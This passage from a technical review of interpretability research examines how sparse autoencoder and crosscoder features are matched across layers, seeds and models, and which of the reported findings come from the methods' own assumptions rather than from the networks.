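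By this rule, more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in later layers. The researchers followed one latent that persisted, for words about panic, from layer 0 to layer 5, with a correlation of at least 0.96 at every step.

Chance is an easy baseline to beat here because most pairs of latents rarely fire together. Between layers 4 and 5, for example, 86% of pairs did so on ten tokens or fewer. A correlation of 0.95 therefore means that two latents are closely related, but so does a correlation of 0.9, which the procedure counts as a disappearance.

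Suppose a latent in layer 4 is active at strength 1 on 1,000 tokens out of a million, and a latent in layer 5 is active at strength 1 on 900 of those tokens and no others. Their correlation is about 0.949. A threshold of 0.95 would count them as two features, one that disappears after layer 4 and one that appears in layer 5, while a threshold of 0.94 would count them as a single feature that becomes slightly more selective.

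The threshold thus brings back an assumption about how much a feature can change and still be the same feature. Balcells and colleagues set it by human judgment. Starting at 0.5, an experimenter looked at random pairs of latents near the current threshold, along with GPT-3.5's descriptions of them, and moved the threshold up or down depending on whether the two latents seemed to mean the same thing. The search ended near 0.95. The descriptions were not always reliable. GPT-3.5 described one latent as responding to padding or cushioning, when it actually responded to the words "pad" and "pads". Still, a threshold is easier to examine than an architecture, since anyone can rerun the count with a different threshold. Balcells and colleagues plotted the number of matches over the whole range and found almost none at a threshold of 1. At 0.2 or lower, a substantial number of latents had more than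 ten matches each.

They also checked whether a feature that disappeared had really left the network or whether the next SAE had merely failed to capture it. If the SAE had missed it, the feature should remain in that SAE's reconstruction error. They looked there along the feature's old direction and found no sign of it. This rules out a missed feature that kept its old direction, but the check would not have detected one that had moved to a new direction.

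### Matching latents by direction

Comparing decoder directions requires no text. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) used the weights of public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer Google model, to match latents across layers. Because activations get larger from layer to layer, they first rescaled each decoder direction by its latent's activation threshold. They then looked for the one-to-one pairing of latents that minimizes the total squared difference between paired weights. Finally, a language model compared the written descriptions of the paired latents.

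Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity declined gradually but remained significant for about five layers. Before layer 10, almost no pairs had the same description. Balagansky and colleagues attributed this largely to the SAEs, whose average number of active latents fluctuated between 59 and 141 in the first few layers but stayed near 75 in the middle of the model. When they substituted SAEs with more even sparsity, the matched latents predicted the next layer's activations better. The SAEs' uneven sparsity had therefore produced part of the apparent difference between early and late layers.

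A one-to-one pairing also gives every latent a partner, even if the next layer has nothing like it. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) dropped this requirement. For each latent in the residual stream, they found the most similar direction in each of three places: the previous layer's residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output. High similarity to the previous layer alone suggests that the feature was carried over, while high similarity to the MLP output alone suggests that the MLP created it. Deciding which similarities count as high again requires thresholds, which the researchers set separately for each layer.

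Laptev and colleagues then tested these similarity-based matches causally. They removed the supposed predecessor from the network's activations and recorded whether the later latent switched off. When they instead removed one of the five most similar latents at random, as a baseline, the success rate fell sharply. This baseline is much harder to beat than removing a random direction, and the drop shows that the closest match carries information that other close matches lack.

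In Gemma, most features in the last third of the model seemed to come from earlier layers, and few new ones appeared after layer 18. Balcells and colleagues had found the opposite trend in GPT-2, with the most turnover in late layers. The two studies also used different SAEs and definitions of a match, so the opposite trends don't establish that the networks themselves differ.

### One dictionary for every layer

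A multi-layer SAE avoids matching by using one encoder and one decoder for all layers. It is an ordinary SAE trained on the residual stream vectors after every layer, with each vector treated as a separate example, so a 12-layer model supplies 12 examples per token. Lawson and colleagues trained these SAEs mainly on Pythia, a family of open language models, with 32 latents active on each vector.

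To measure persistence, they used the variance of the layer number to calculate how widely each latent's activity is spread over layers, and divided the variance on a single token by the variance over all tokens. Suppose a latent is active only at layer 3 on half of its tokens and only at layer 9 on the rest. Over all tokens, the layer number has a mean of 6 and a variance of 9, but on any one token the variance is zero, so the ratio is 0. If the latent were equally active at layers 3 and 9 on every token, both variances would be 9 and the ratio would be 1.

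Lawson and colleagues found ratios of roughly 0.01 to 0.1, close to the first case. Over all tokens, however, the latents were spread widely across layers, and the average variance for one latent was between 54% and 88% of the variance for all latents together. The same latent was useful at many layers, but the layers differed from token to token.

Drifting directions alone would not produce this pattern, since drift would tie each latent to the same few layers on every token. The researchers also tried to correct for drift with a "tuned lens", a learned map for each layer that brings its activations closer to the form they have at the last layer. Latents then stayed active over somewhat more layers on a single token, but the overall result held. The limit of 32 active latents may explain some of this result, because a feature that is still present at the next layer, but no longer among the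 32 strongest, would seem to have disappeared.

Lawson and colleagues started with a design closer to a crosscoder, which joined the activations from all layers into one long vector. They abandoned it because it would have produced a single set of latent activations for all layers, so they could not have plotted how a latent's activity changed from layer to layer.

An even simpler check is to train an SAE on one layer and apply it unchanged to others. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) reports this check for an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The unexplained fraction of the variance was 0.14 at layer 8, 0.30 at layer 7 and 0.25 at layer 9. It was 0.77 at layer 4 and 1.38 at layer 10, which is worse than always predicting the average activation. This check needs no threshold for a match, but it cannot show whether a feature has disappeared or changed direction or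 scale. One latent that was active on 1–3% of tokens at layer 8 was active on 84–99% at layer 10, probably because the activations as a whole had shifted.

### Different seeds, different latents

Matching separate SAEs makes sense only if two SAEs find roughly the same latents when the underlying features are the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and they differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights.

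They then ran the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents were shared. Across nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared 30% of them.

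At least some of the unshared latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its written description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.865 out of 1, but its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Anyone who trained only the second SAE would probably not have known about this latent.

These results are a serious problem for cross-layer matching. If two SAEs on the same layer share 42% of their latents, a 42% match between neighboring layers is no evidence that anything changed between them. The share of latents that persist across layers should therefore be reported with the share that match between same-layer SAEs differing only in their seed. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that over 90% of latents recurred across seeds in smaller SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, so seeds may account for only part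 of the turnover that Balcells and colleagues reported.

The positive results on Gemma have a different weakness. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the public Gemma SAEs had started from the same seed, and concluded that the successful matches Balagansky and colleagues found probably depended on this. The matches Laptev and colleagues found on Gemma may also have depended on it. But the shared seed is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the initial weights had fixed where each latent ended up, the latents of neighboring layers would have matched in their original order, but Balagansky and colleagues found large errors when they left the order unchanged.

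Instability varies by tool. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Adding latents or allowing more of them to be active reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. A crosscoder avoids mismatches between layers, but retraining it from another seed could give all layers a different set of latents, which a researcher who trains only one crosscoder would not notice.

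Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined which latents fail to recur. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted, for each latent in one SAE, how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The best match among the same number of random directions would have an average similarity of about 0.14. The mean recurrence rate was about 75%, but few latents were near the mean. Most recurred in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group in almost none.

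The unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them also harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents did, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable ones, which more than made up for their lower activity.

Although the individual directions did not recur, the space they spanned largely did. For example, one SAE might cover a three-dimensional region with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another with (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both sets span the same space, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so a threshold of 0.7 would produce no matches. Matching whole subspaces, or only the latents that recur across seeds, would avoid many of these false differences, but both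 require training several SAEs per layer.

A latent's direction also doesn't show when the latent is active. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared the effects of matched latents. In two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, Li removed a latent's contribution from one layer and recorded the change in the model's output, then did the same with the matching latent from an SAE with another seed. The match passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of matches passed, depending on the model, layer and SAE size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with fixed random decoder directions, so a lenient test doesn't explain the passes.

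Li also derived a measure that needs only the activations at the layer in question:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the two latents' activations over all positions in the images, and r is the size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. The error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². Keeping the error at or below 0.25 requires cρ to be at least 0.87. Two latents with a direction similarity of 0.7, the usual threshold for a match, would exceed this limit even if they were active in exactly the same places. Predictions about the output based on this measure were wrong for at most 1.3% of the matches in any setting. Many published matches at 0.7 may therefore pair latents that are related but not interchangeable.

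### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts the case for testing in general terms. It treats an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler model that answers questions about the network. To define the task, a researcher has to choose:

- the queries, such as "What would the output be if this activation were zero?", and how much weight each one has
- the admissible explanations, such as circuits or sparse sums of directions
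- a discrepancy measure for the distance between the surrogate's answer and the network's

The best explanation is the admissible one with the smallest average discrepancy over the queries. For a crosscoder, the queries are about the activation at each layer for each token, the discrepancy is the squared error, and an explanation is admissible if each latent has one activation for all layers. A built-in assumption limits which explanations are admissible, so an explanation that violates it cannot be chosen, however well it would fit.

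The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail. With estimation error, the result varies with the seed, the data or the settings, or the analysis ignores the number of tests. With misspecification, even the best admissible explanation fits badly. With non-identifiability, several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Finally, the measured quantity may not support the claim, for example when a researcher reads a concept from the activations and concludes that the network uses it.

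The subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found suggest that much seed instability comes from non-identifiability rather than estimation error. If many sets of directions describe the same region equally well, training more SAEs will produce more of these sets instead of averaging out the differences between them.

The paper includes a minimal example of non-identifiability. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A, one with only B, and one with both all reproduce the output for every input. A preference for small circuits excludes the correct circuit, which has both units, and leaves a tie between the other two. Interventions rule out the two smaller circuits. If X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Likewise, setting B to 1 rules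 out the circuit with only A.

In this case, a built-in preference for simplicity gave the wrong answer, which a further test corrected. When many explanations fit the same observations, as with SAEs, the paper still recommends built-in restrictions on which ones are allowed. It recommends more varied interventions when a network has redundant causes, as in this example.

The choice of null model can change the conclusion. With the film reviews, classifiers trained on the real BERT's activations beat guessing at every layer, but they did not significantly beat classifiers trained on the activations of 100 copies with random weights at any layer. In another experiment, the task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia 160M. Here the null model kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors the model starts with, and randomized only the layers above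 them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and still explained 38% after passing through all the random layers. By the end of the model, the trained layers did significantly better than the random ones, so they had added or preserved some spatial information. A researcher who compared the trained layers only with guessing would have attributed all the spatial information to them, including what came from the embeddings.

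One natural null model for cross-layer persistence is a network with random weights. Rotating one layer's activations, together with its SAE, tests only the narrower claim that features keep their directions across layers. The rotation leaves every latent's activity unchanged, so matches by co-activation remain, but matches by direction should fall to chance.

### Selecting and testing on the same data

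The dead salmon appeared to show brain activity because the analysis ran so many tests. A brain scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one. If 10,000 voxels contain only noise, about ten will still pass a threshold of p < 0.001. Correcting for the number of tests solves the problem.

In 2009, Vul and colleagues described a related problem that correcting the threshold does not solve. Suppose researchers scan 20 volunteers, find the voxels whose activity correlates with a personality score, and report the correlation in those voxels from the same scans. With 20 people, a voxel needs a correlation of about 0.68 to reach p < 0.001, so every selected voxel will show at least that much, even if the true correlation is zero everywhere. In that case, the average correlation in the same voxels would be close to zero in 20 new volunteers.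 Researchers therefore need separate scans for choosing the voxels and measuring the effect.

Matching latents involves the same kind of selection. The best match among 24,576 candidates is chosen partly because of chance features of the sample, so its similarity will tend to be lower on new text. With 10 million tokens this matters little for common latents, but Balcells and colleagues warn that for rare ones, fewer than ten joint activations can produce a spurious correlation.

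Li guarded against this by training the SAEs on the first 4,000 images, using another 500 to make predictions about the matches, and scoring those predictions on a further 500. Li fixed the passing mark before measuring the three main settings, and later repeated the scoring on 500 fresh images. The formula for the error at a single layer came after the first results, and Li labels it post hoc.

Such precautions matter more for researchers who look for structure afterward, because they make more choices. Balcells and colleagues first tried matching by decoder direction, then switched to correlations after unpromising early results. Laptev and colleagues, using different SAEs, found direction valuable. Both decisions were reasonable, but a researcher who tries several measures and keeps the one that shows the expected structure makes it harder for the test to fail. The crosscoder's assumption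 is at least fixed and visible before training.

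## Whether any structure can be found without assuming some

Even the methods in the last section assume that activations are sparse sums of directions. We can drop that assumption too, and infer the decomposition from the activations alone, only if the decomposition is identifiable. This means that the data determine it uniquely, apart from trivial changes such as renumbering the parts.

### Rotating two sources

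Suppose a network builds two-dimensional activations from two sources, with strengths s₁ and s₂ along perpendicular directions of length 1:

x = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂

A researcher sees many values of x and wants to recover d₁ and d₂. This is impossible if the strengths are independent Gaussians with the same variance. The density at x then depends only on s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from the origin, so the cloud of points is round. The same points also have independent Gaussian strengths along any other perpendicular pair of directions, so more data would not help.

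Suppose that only one source is active at a time, with strength 1 or −1. Strengths can be negative in this example, so the L1 penalty sums their absolute values. Along the true directions, each point has one strength of size 1 and one of 0, so the penalty is 1. If the researcher turns both directions by 45 degrees, each point has two strengths of size about 0.71, and the penalty rises to about 1.41. At an angle θ, the penalty is |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is lowest when the directions line up with the sources, so in this case minimizing the penalty recovers the true directions.

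But the penalty also produces axes when the data has none. If the points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, the average penalty is 4/π, or about 1.27, for every perpendicular pair of directions. If the two directions meet at some other angle φ, the average rises to 1.27 / sin φ. Training will therefore settle on a perpendicular pair, and the pair's orientation will depend on the starting weights and on random variation in the sample.

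| Data | Average L1 cost, original directions | After a 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
| One source at a time, strength ±1 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Even circle, radius 1 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Two independent Gaussians, variance 1 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

The returned directions look equally neat in all three cases. The cases differ in how much the loss rises when the researcher rotates the directions, and in whether a new sample gives the same directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found unstable latents whose directions changed with the seed, while the space they spanned largely did not. These latents behave more like the circle than like the separate sources.

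### What the impossibility theorem requires

Independent component analysis, a standard statistical method, can recover independent sources from a linear mixture as long as they are not Gaussian. This guarantee does not hold if the mixture is nonlinear.

A learned description is "disentangled" if each number in it tracks one underlying factor, such as an object's position in an image. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) considered any list z of two or more independent factors with a probability density. They proved that there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z. If some function g turns z into images, then applying f⁻¹ followed by g turns f(z) into the same images. A method that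 sees only the images therefore cannot tell whether z or f(z) produced them.

One such function builds on the Gaussian example. It takes two independent factors, each equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, and converts each to the Gaussian value at the same percentile. It then rotates the pair by 45 degrees and converts the results back to percentiles. The point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0), then (0.91, 0.91), and finally (0.82, 0.82). The new factors are also independent and evenly distributed, but changing either original factor changes both new ones.

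The theorem applies only when nothing limits how the factors produce the data and the factors have a density, which rules out features that are exactly zero much of the time. So it does not show that sparse dictionary learning must fail. Locatello and colleagues concluded more narrowly that assumptions are needed about both the method and the data. The method must prefer some solutions to others, and the preferred solution must be the true one for that data.

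They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known factors, using six methods that reward independence in different ways. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without the true labels. Each model describes an image with a random sample around a mean. Stronger penalties generally made the sampled values less correlated, as the losses rewarded, but the means, which researchers usually use, generally became more correlated. Only one method kept correlation in the means consistently low, and its loss penalized that correlation directly.

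### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Mathematicians have proved that sparse sums of directions can be identified under certain conditions. The classical condition uses the spark of a dictionary of directions, which is the smallest number of them that are linearly dependent. If each data point combines at most k directions, k must be less than half the spark. Otherwise two different sparse combinations could give the same point.

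The three directions from the SAE example in the first section, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), have a spark of 3, so combinations are unique only for k = 1. With k = 2, the activation (3, 4) can be written either as five times the third direction or as three times the first plus four times the second, so the choice between them depended on the penalty.

In n dimensions, any n + 1 directions are linearly dependent, so k, the number of active features, can be at most n/2. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, which allows up to 384 active features, far more than most SAEs use. But a few related features can be enough to violate the condition. If the direction for "red square" is a combination of those for "red" and "square", those three directions are dependent, so the spark is at most 3 however many dimensions there are.

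The spark condition makes the strengths unique for a known dictionary. To recover the dictionary as well, the data must contain enough different combinations. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that for m directions with at most k active, a suitable set of

N = k × (number of ways to choose k of the m directions)²

data points is enough. Any other dictionary that explains those points with at most k active directions must then be the same one, up to the order and scale of the directions. With 24,576 directions and only two active at a time, N is about 1.8 × 10¹⁷. This number is sufficient, not necessary, and random samples typically give uniqueness once there are enough of them. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) cites results that need only about r log r samples for r directions, if the codes are random and k is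 at most on the order of √r. Those results are for dictionaries with no more directions than dimensions, though, and superposition requires more.

All these theorems start from data that really are sparse sums, and they do not apply to activations that are not.

### What an optimal dictionary leaves out

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* takes the opposite approach. It makes no assumption about where the data came from and derives what any optimum of the L1 objective must look like. One of its conditions concerns pairs of latents. Let θ be the angle between the decoder directions of latents A and B, and let

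r = (activation of A) / (mean activation of A) − 1

so that r is −1 whenever A is inactive. At an optimum, −cos θ has to lie between the lowest and highest values that r takes on tokens where B is inactive. Two sparse, independent features pass easily. While B is inactive, A is sometimes inactive and sometimes at more than twice its mean, so r covers the whole range from −1 to 1 and any angle is allowed.

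Features in a hierarchy do not meet this condition. Let A be "labrador" and B be "dog". Whenever "dog" is inactive, "labrador" is too, so r is always −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which would make the two directions identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both latents, even if the network represents both concepts. It can replace "dog" with one latent per breed (feature splitting), or keep a "dog" latent that stays inactive on labradors (feature absorption). Researchers have observed both in SAEs, so the absence of a hierarchy in an SAE is not evidence that the network lacks one.

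Real SAEs appear to satisfy this condition. Among 3,700 frequently active latents of an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, no pair violated it on web text like that used for training. Some pairs violated it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, so checking the condition could be an easy way to detect that an SAE no longer suits its data.

The number of latents is another assumption. With enough latents, the L1 objective has an optimum with one latent for every direction in which data points lie from the SAE's offset. On the circle, each point lies in its own direction. With four evenly spaced latents (now restricted to positive activations), the highest L1 penalty for any point on the circle is 1.41. With eight it is 1.08, and with sixteen 1.02. Every increase lowers the penalty, so the number of "features" found on a circle is essentially the number of latents the researcher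 provided.

### Whether interventions can settle it

The results above do not cover experiments that change activations inside the network. Causal abstraction is the most developed theory of how to use such experiments. Under this theory, researchers represent a proposed algorithm as a chain of variables and test whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

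Suppose the task is to say whether two pairs of objects are alike in being "same" or "different", that is, to compute (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). One candidate algorithm first computes the left equality and then the answer. On the base input (a, a, b, b), both equalities are true and the answer is "true". On a source input (c, d, b, b), the left equality is false. If one runs the algorithm on the base input but inserts the left equality from the source, the answer becomes "false". This is an interchange intervention. In the network it has four steps:

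1. Record the activation at one layer for the base input and for the source input.
2. Apply an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites an activation in new coordinates.
3. Replace the coordinates assigned to the left equality in the base with those from the source.
4. Apply φ⁻¹ and let the network compute its output from the result.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Distributed alignment search, the usual method, trains φ to maximize this share. Researchers normally restrict φ to rotations, which assumes that the variables occupy linear subspaces.

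Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always give different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
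- The network is large enough to lay out the algorithm's variables in order, with a spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The first four conditions are mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues showed that the second almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The theorem covers only swaps whose values come from actual inputs, but those are the swaps researchers use in practice.

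Each activation belongs to exactly one input, so the alignment map φ can in effect look up the input, compute the algorithm's variable from it and store the result in a coordinate. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can map the result to an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The alignment map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network provides little more than an encoding of the input and a way to produce each output.

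### Perfect scores on random networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, first on small three-layer networks that had learned the equality task. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially at the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept its variables. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, so it no longer suggested a particular location. Even on networks with random weights, the most complex map scored over 80% in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

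They then tested the Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger of the four model sizes learn the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% on randomly initialized models of all four sizes, even though these models do not meet the theorem's fifth condition. In the 410-million-parameter model, the ability appears around step 3,000 of training, yet an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly at every step. Linear maps scored nearly perfectly only in the fully trained model.

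One further test did separate the random network from the trained one. In the main experiment, the researchers trained and tested the map on data containing the same names. When they used different names for testing, they could no longer align the algorithm with the random network. In the trained network, the non-linear map remained perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. The earlier score on the random network apparently depended on the map learning particular names.

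Non-linear maps can fail to distinguish the algorithm a network uses from one it doesn't. Sutter and colleagues trained each network to solve a logic task with one of two known algorithms. In the second layer, linear maps scored perfectly for the algorithm the network used and about 65% or 75% for the other. Non-linear maps scored almost perfectly for both on held-out data.

This is weaker evidence for linear maps than it looks, because the networks had been set up to favor them. During training, the researchers required each network to hold the algorithm's variables in designated neurons, and a linear map will almost certainly find a variable stored that way. The experiment shows that linear maps can identify the right algorithm if the network stores its variables linearly, but whether networks do store them linearly is the point in dispute.

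Restricting the maps to linear ones blocks the proof, because a linear map cannot look up arbitrary inputs, but nothing in causal abstraction justifies the restriction. If a linear map fails, the network may lack the variable or may store it non-linearly. A non-linear map could find a variable stored non-linearly, but it could also succeed even if the network lacks the variable. Sutter and colleagues noted that linear maps follow the network's own progress more closely. They were inclined to count this in favor of linearity but could not justify doing so formally.

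### Spurious features with linear maps

Linear maps can also find features that the network does not have. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can join two unrelated directions into such a feature. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and the other changes the output.

Suppose one coordinate of an activation records the gender of a sentence's subject, with −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the network never uses it to choose a verb. A second coordinate controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values "are". Both subjects are singular, so "man" is (−2, −1) and "woman" is (2, −1). If we replace only the component of "man" along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with that of "woman", we add (2, 2) and get (0, 1), so the network continues with "are". The reverse swap gives (0, −3) and "is". Both swaps match an algorithm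 in which women take plural verbs, even though the network gives "is" for both original activations.

The researchers proved that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever both directions exist and the inputs are separated clearly enough. They found the false gender rule in Pythia 1B by adding a small linear step on two coordinates to the usual rotation. With the same method, they found a more plausible variable in Llama 3.1 8B, the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition. For example, 27 + 64 requires a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so inserting the second sum's carry value into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. The swaps generally produced such changes.

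But removing the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found only reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly relies on the subspace to add, even though the subspace can control the answer. It isn't conclusive, because networks sometimes compensate for a missing part.

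The geometry also differed. For ordinary agreement between singular or plural subjects and their verbs, the direction that separated the inputs could be aligned with the direction that changed the output, but for the carry and the false gender rule, the two directions were perpendicular. The accuracy of a swap experiment alone would not reveal this difference. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that even exact agreement under interventions does not determine where in the network each variable is represented.

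### The reply from the philosophy of computation

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised a version of this problem. They argued that if implementing a computation requires only some mapping from physical states to computational ones, almost anything implements almost any computation. David Chalmers and others replied that the mapping must also preserve causal structure, part by part. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) interpret the 2025 theorem as a stronger triviality argument, because it holds even with this causal requirement.

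Geiger and colleagues accept its conclusion. On their account, a network does implement every algorithm that some map can match to it, in the minimal sense that an experimenter can use the map to control the output. But most of these algorithms don't explain anything. Researchers usually want to know what the network will do on new inputs or after more training, rather than account for a fixed list of inputs and outputs, and a contrived map doesn't help them predict that. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behavior on altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison with the currency changed. They expect the right restriction on maps to differ between systems and tasks.

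This justifies an assumption by its consequences rather than by the definition, which seems right. It also fits the result with unfamiliar names. But the inputs have to differ in kind from the training data, because the parasite features and the match to the wrong logic algorithm both held up on unseen examples of the same kind.

### Assumptions that could fail

Researchers must limit which descriptions of a network they allow, whether or not they use interventions. They must also assume that the network resembles those descriptions. More specific assumptions, such as linearity, the L1 penalty, the number of latents and sharing across layers, are choices. Testing assumptions after training makes these choices easier to change, but researchers still have to make them.

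Independent support for a structural assumption has to come from a test that the assumption could have failed. For sparsity, the test might be whether rotating the directions raises the loss much more than it does for data with the same variances but no preferred axes. For a causal variable, it might be whether removing the variable harms performance on the task, or whether the variable helps researchers correctly predict what happens on unfamiliar inputs.

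The network's architecture can also give a reason to prefer particular axes. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so it treats the neurons' axes differently from other directions. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), but rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees, applying ReLU and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Applying ReLU along different axes therefore changes the computation. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) builds on this to compare two networks. If their activations at adjacent layers agree up to a linear map and a shift, the individual axes must also agree up to order and scale, provided that the task is hard enough and the networks really use their nonlinearities. The result doesn't depend on a sparsity penalty, but it concerns neurons that pass through a nonlinearity. It gives no comparable reason to prefer particular axes in the residual stream, where most SAEs and crosscoders operate.

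## Whether features labelled shared or exclusive to one model really are

A researcher can look for what finetuning added to a model by finding crosscoder latents whose decoder vector is long for the finetuned model and near zero for the base model. Lindsey and colleagues tried this on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model in an October 2024 note, using a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of both.

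The latents fell into three clear groups. Most had vectors of similar length for both models, while between four and five thousand had a substantial vector only for the base model, and about as many only for the finetuned one. As one would hope, some base-only latents responded to the kind of human-assistant exchanges that Claude is trained to avoid. But Lindsey and colleagues picked these examples by hand, and they could not immediately interpret most of the exclusive latents.

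Safety researchers could use a list of finetuned-only latents to find new behavior without knowing in advance what to look for, but if the list were unreliable, they would end up investigating differences that don't exist.

Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the L1 penalty can produce exclusive latents for concepts that both models have. They used the same measure as Lindsey and colleagues, the relative norm difference:

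Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

Here d_chat and d_base are a latent's decoder vectors for the chat model and the base model. Δ is 1 if the base vector is zero, 0 if the chat vector is zero, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. Minder and colleagues count a latent as chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, which means the base vector is at most a fifth as long as the chat vector. They count it as base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, and as shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6.

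### Complete Shrinkage

Suppose a latent has activation f on some token, and one of the models contains the concept at strength a along the latent's direction. If the decoder vector for that model has length c, the latent adds

f²(a − c)² + λfc

to the loss. The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the L1 penalty. The loss is lowest at

c = a − λ/(2f)

or at c = 0 if this number is negative. With f = 1 and λ = 0.5, the penalty takes 0.25 off the length of each vector. A concept of strength 1 in the chat model keeps a vector of length 0.75. If the same concept has strength 0.2 in the base model, the formula gives −0.05, so training cuts the base vector to zero. Δ is then exactly 1 and the latent counts as chat-only, although the base model has the concept too. Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage. The base model's part of the concept ends up in the reconstruction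 error.

With the true strengths of 1 and 0.2, Δ would have been 0.9, so this latent was already on the border. But the penalty can also make a latent count as exclusive when its true Δ is further from the border. If the concept has strength 0.4 in the base model, the penalty shrinks the base vector to 0.15, a fifth of the chat vector's 0.75. This raises Δ from its true value of 0.8 to 0.9, so a concept that is 40% as strong in the base model as in the chat model counts as exclusive to the chat model.

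Lindsey and colleagues chose a penalty that sums the decoder norms partly because it removes small vectors, which makes model-specific latents easier to find. But removing small vectors also makes some shared latents look model-specific.

### Latent Decoupling

The L1 penalty also allows a crosscoder to represent one shared concept with two exclusive latents. Suppose a concept has the same unit vector in both models and always has strength 1 when present. It is present in both models on 80 tokens, in only the chat model on 10, and in only the base model on another 10.

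An accurate description needs three latents: a shared one active on 80 tokens, a chat-only one active on 10 and a base-only one active on 10. Leaving out the factor λ, their total L1 penalty is 80 × 2 + 10 + 10 = 180. Two latents, one chat-only and one base-only, can reconstruct the same activations with the same penalty if each is active on 90 tokens. This second description also leaves a latent free to represent something else. The effect is called Latent Decoupling, and it produces a "chat-only" latent that is exclusive to the chat model on just 10 of its 90 tokens.

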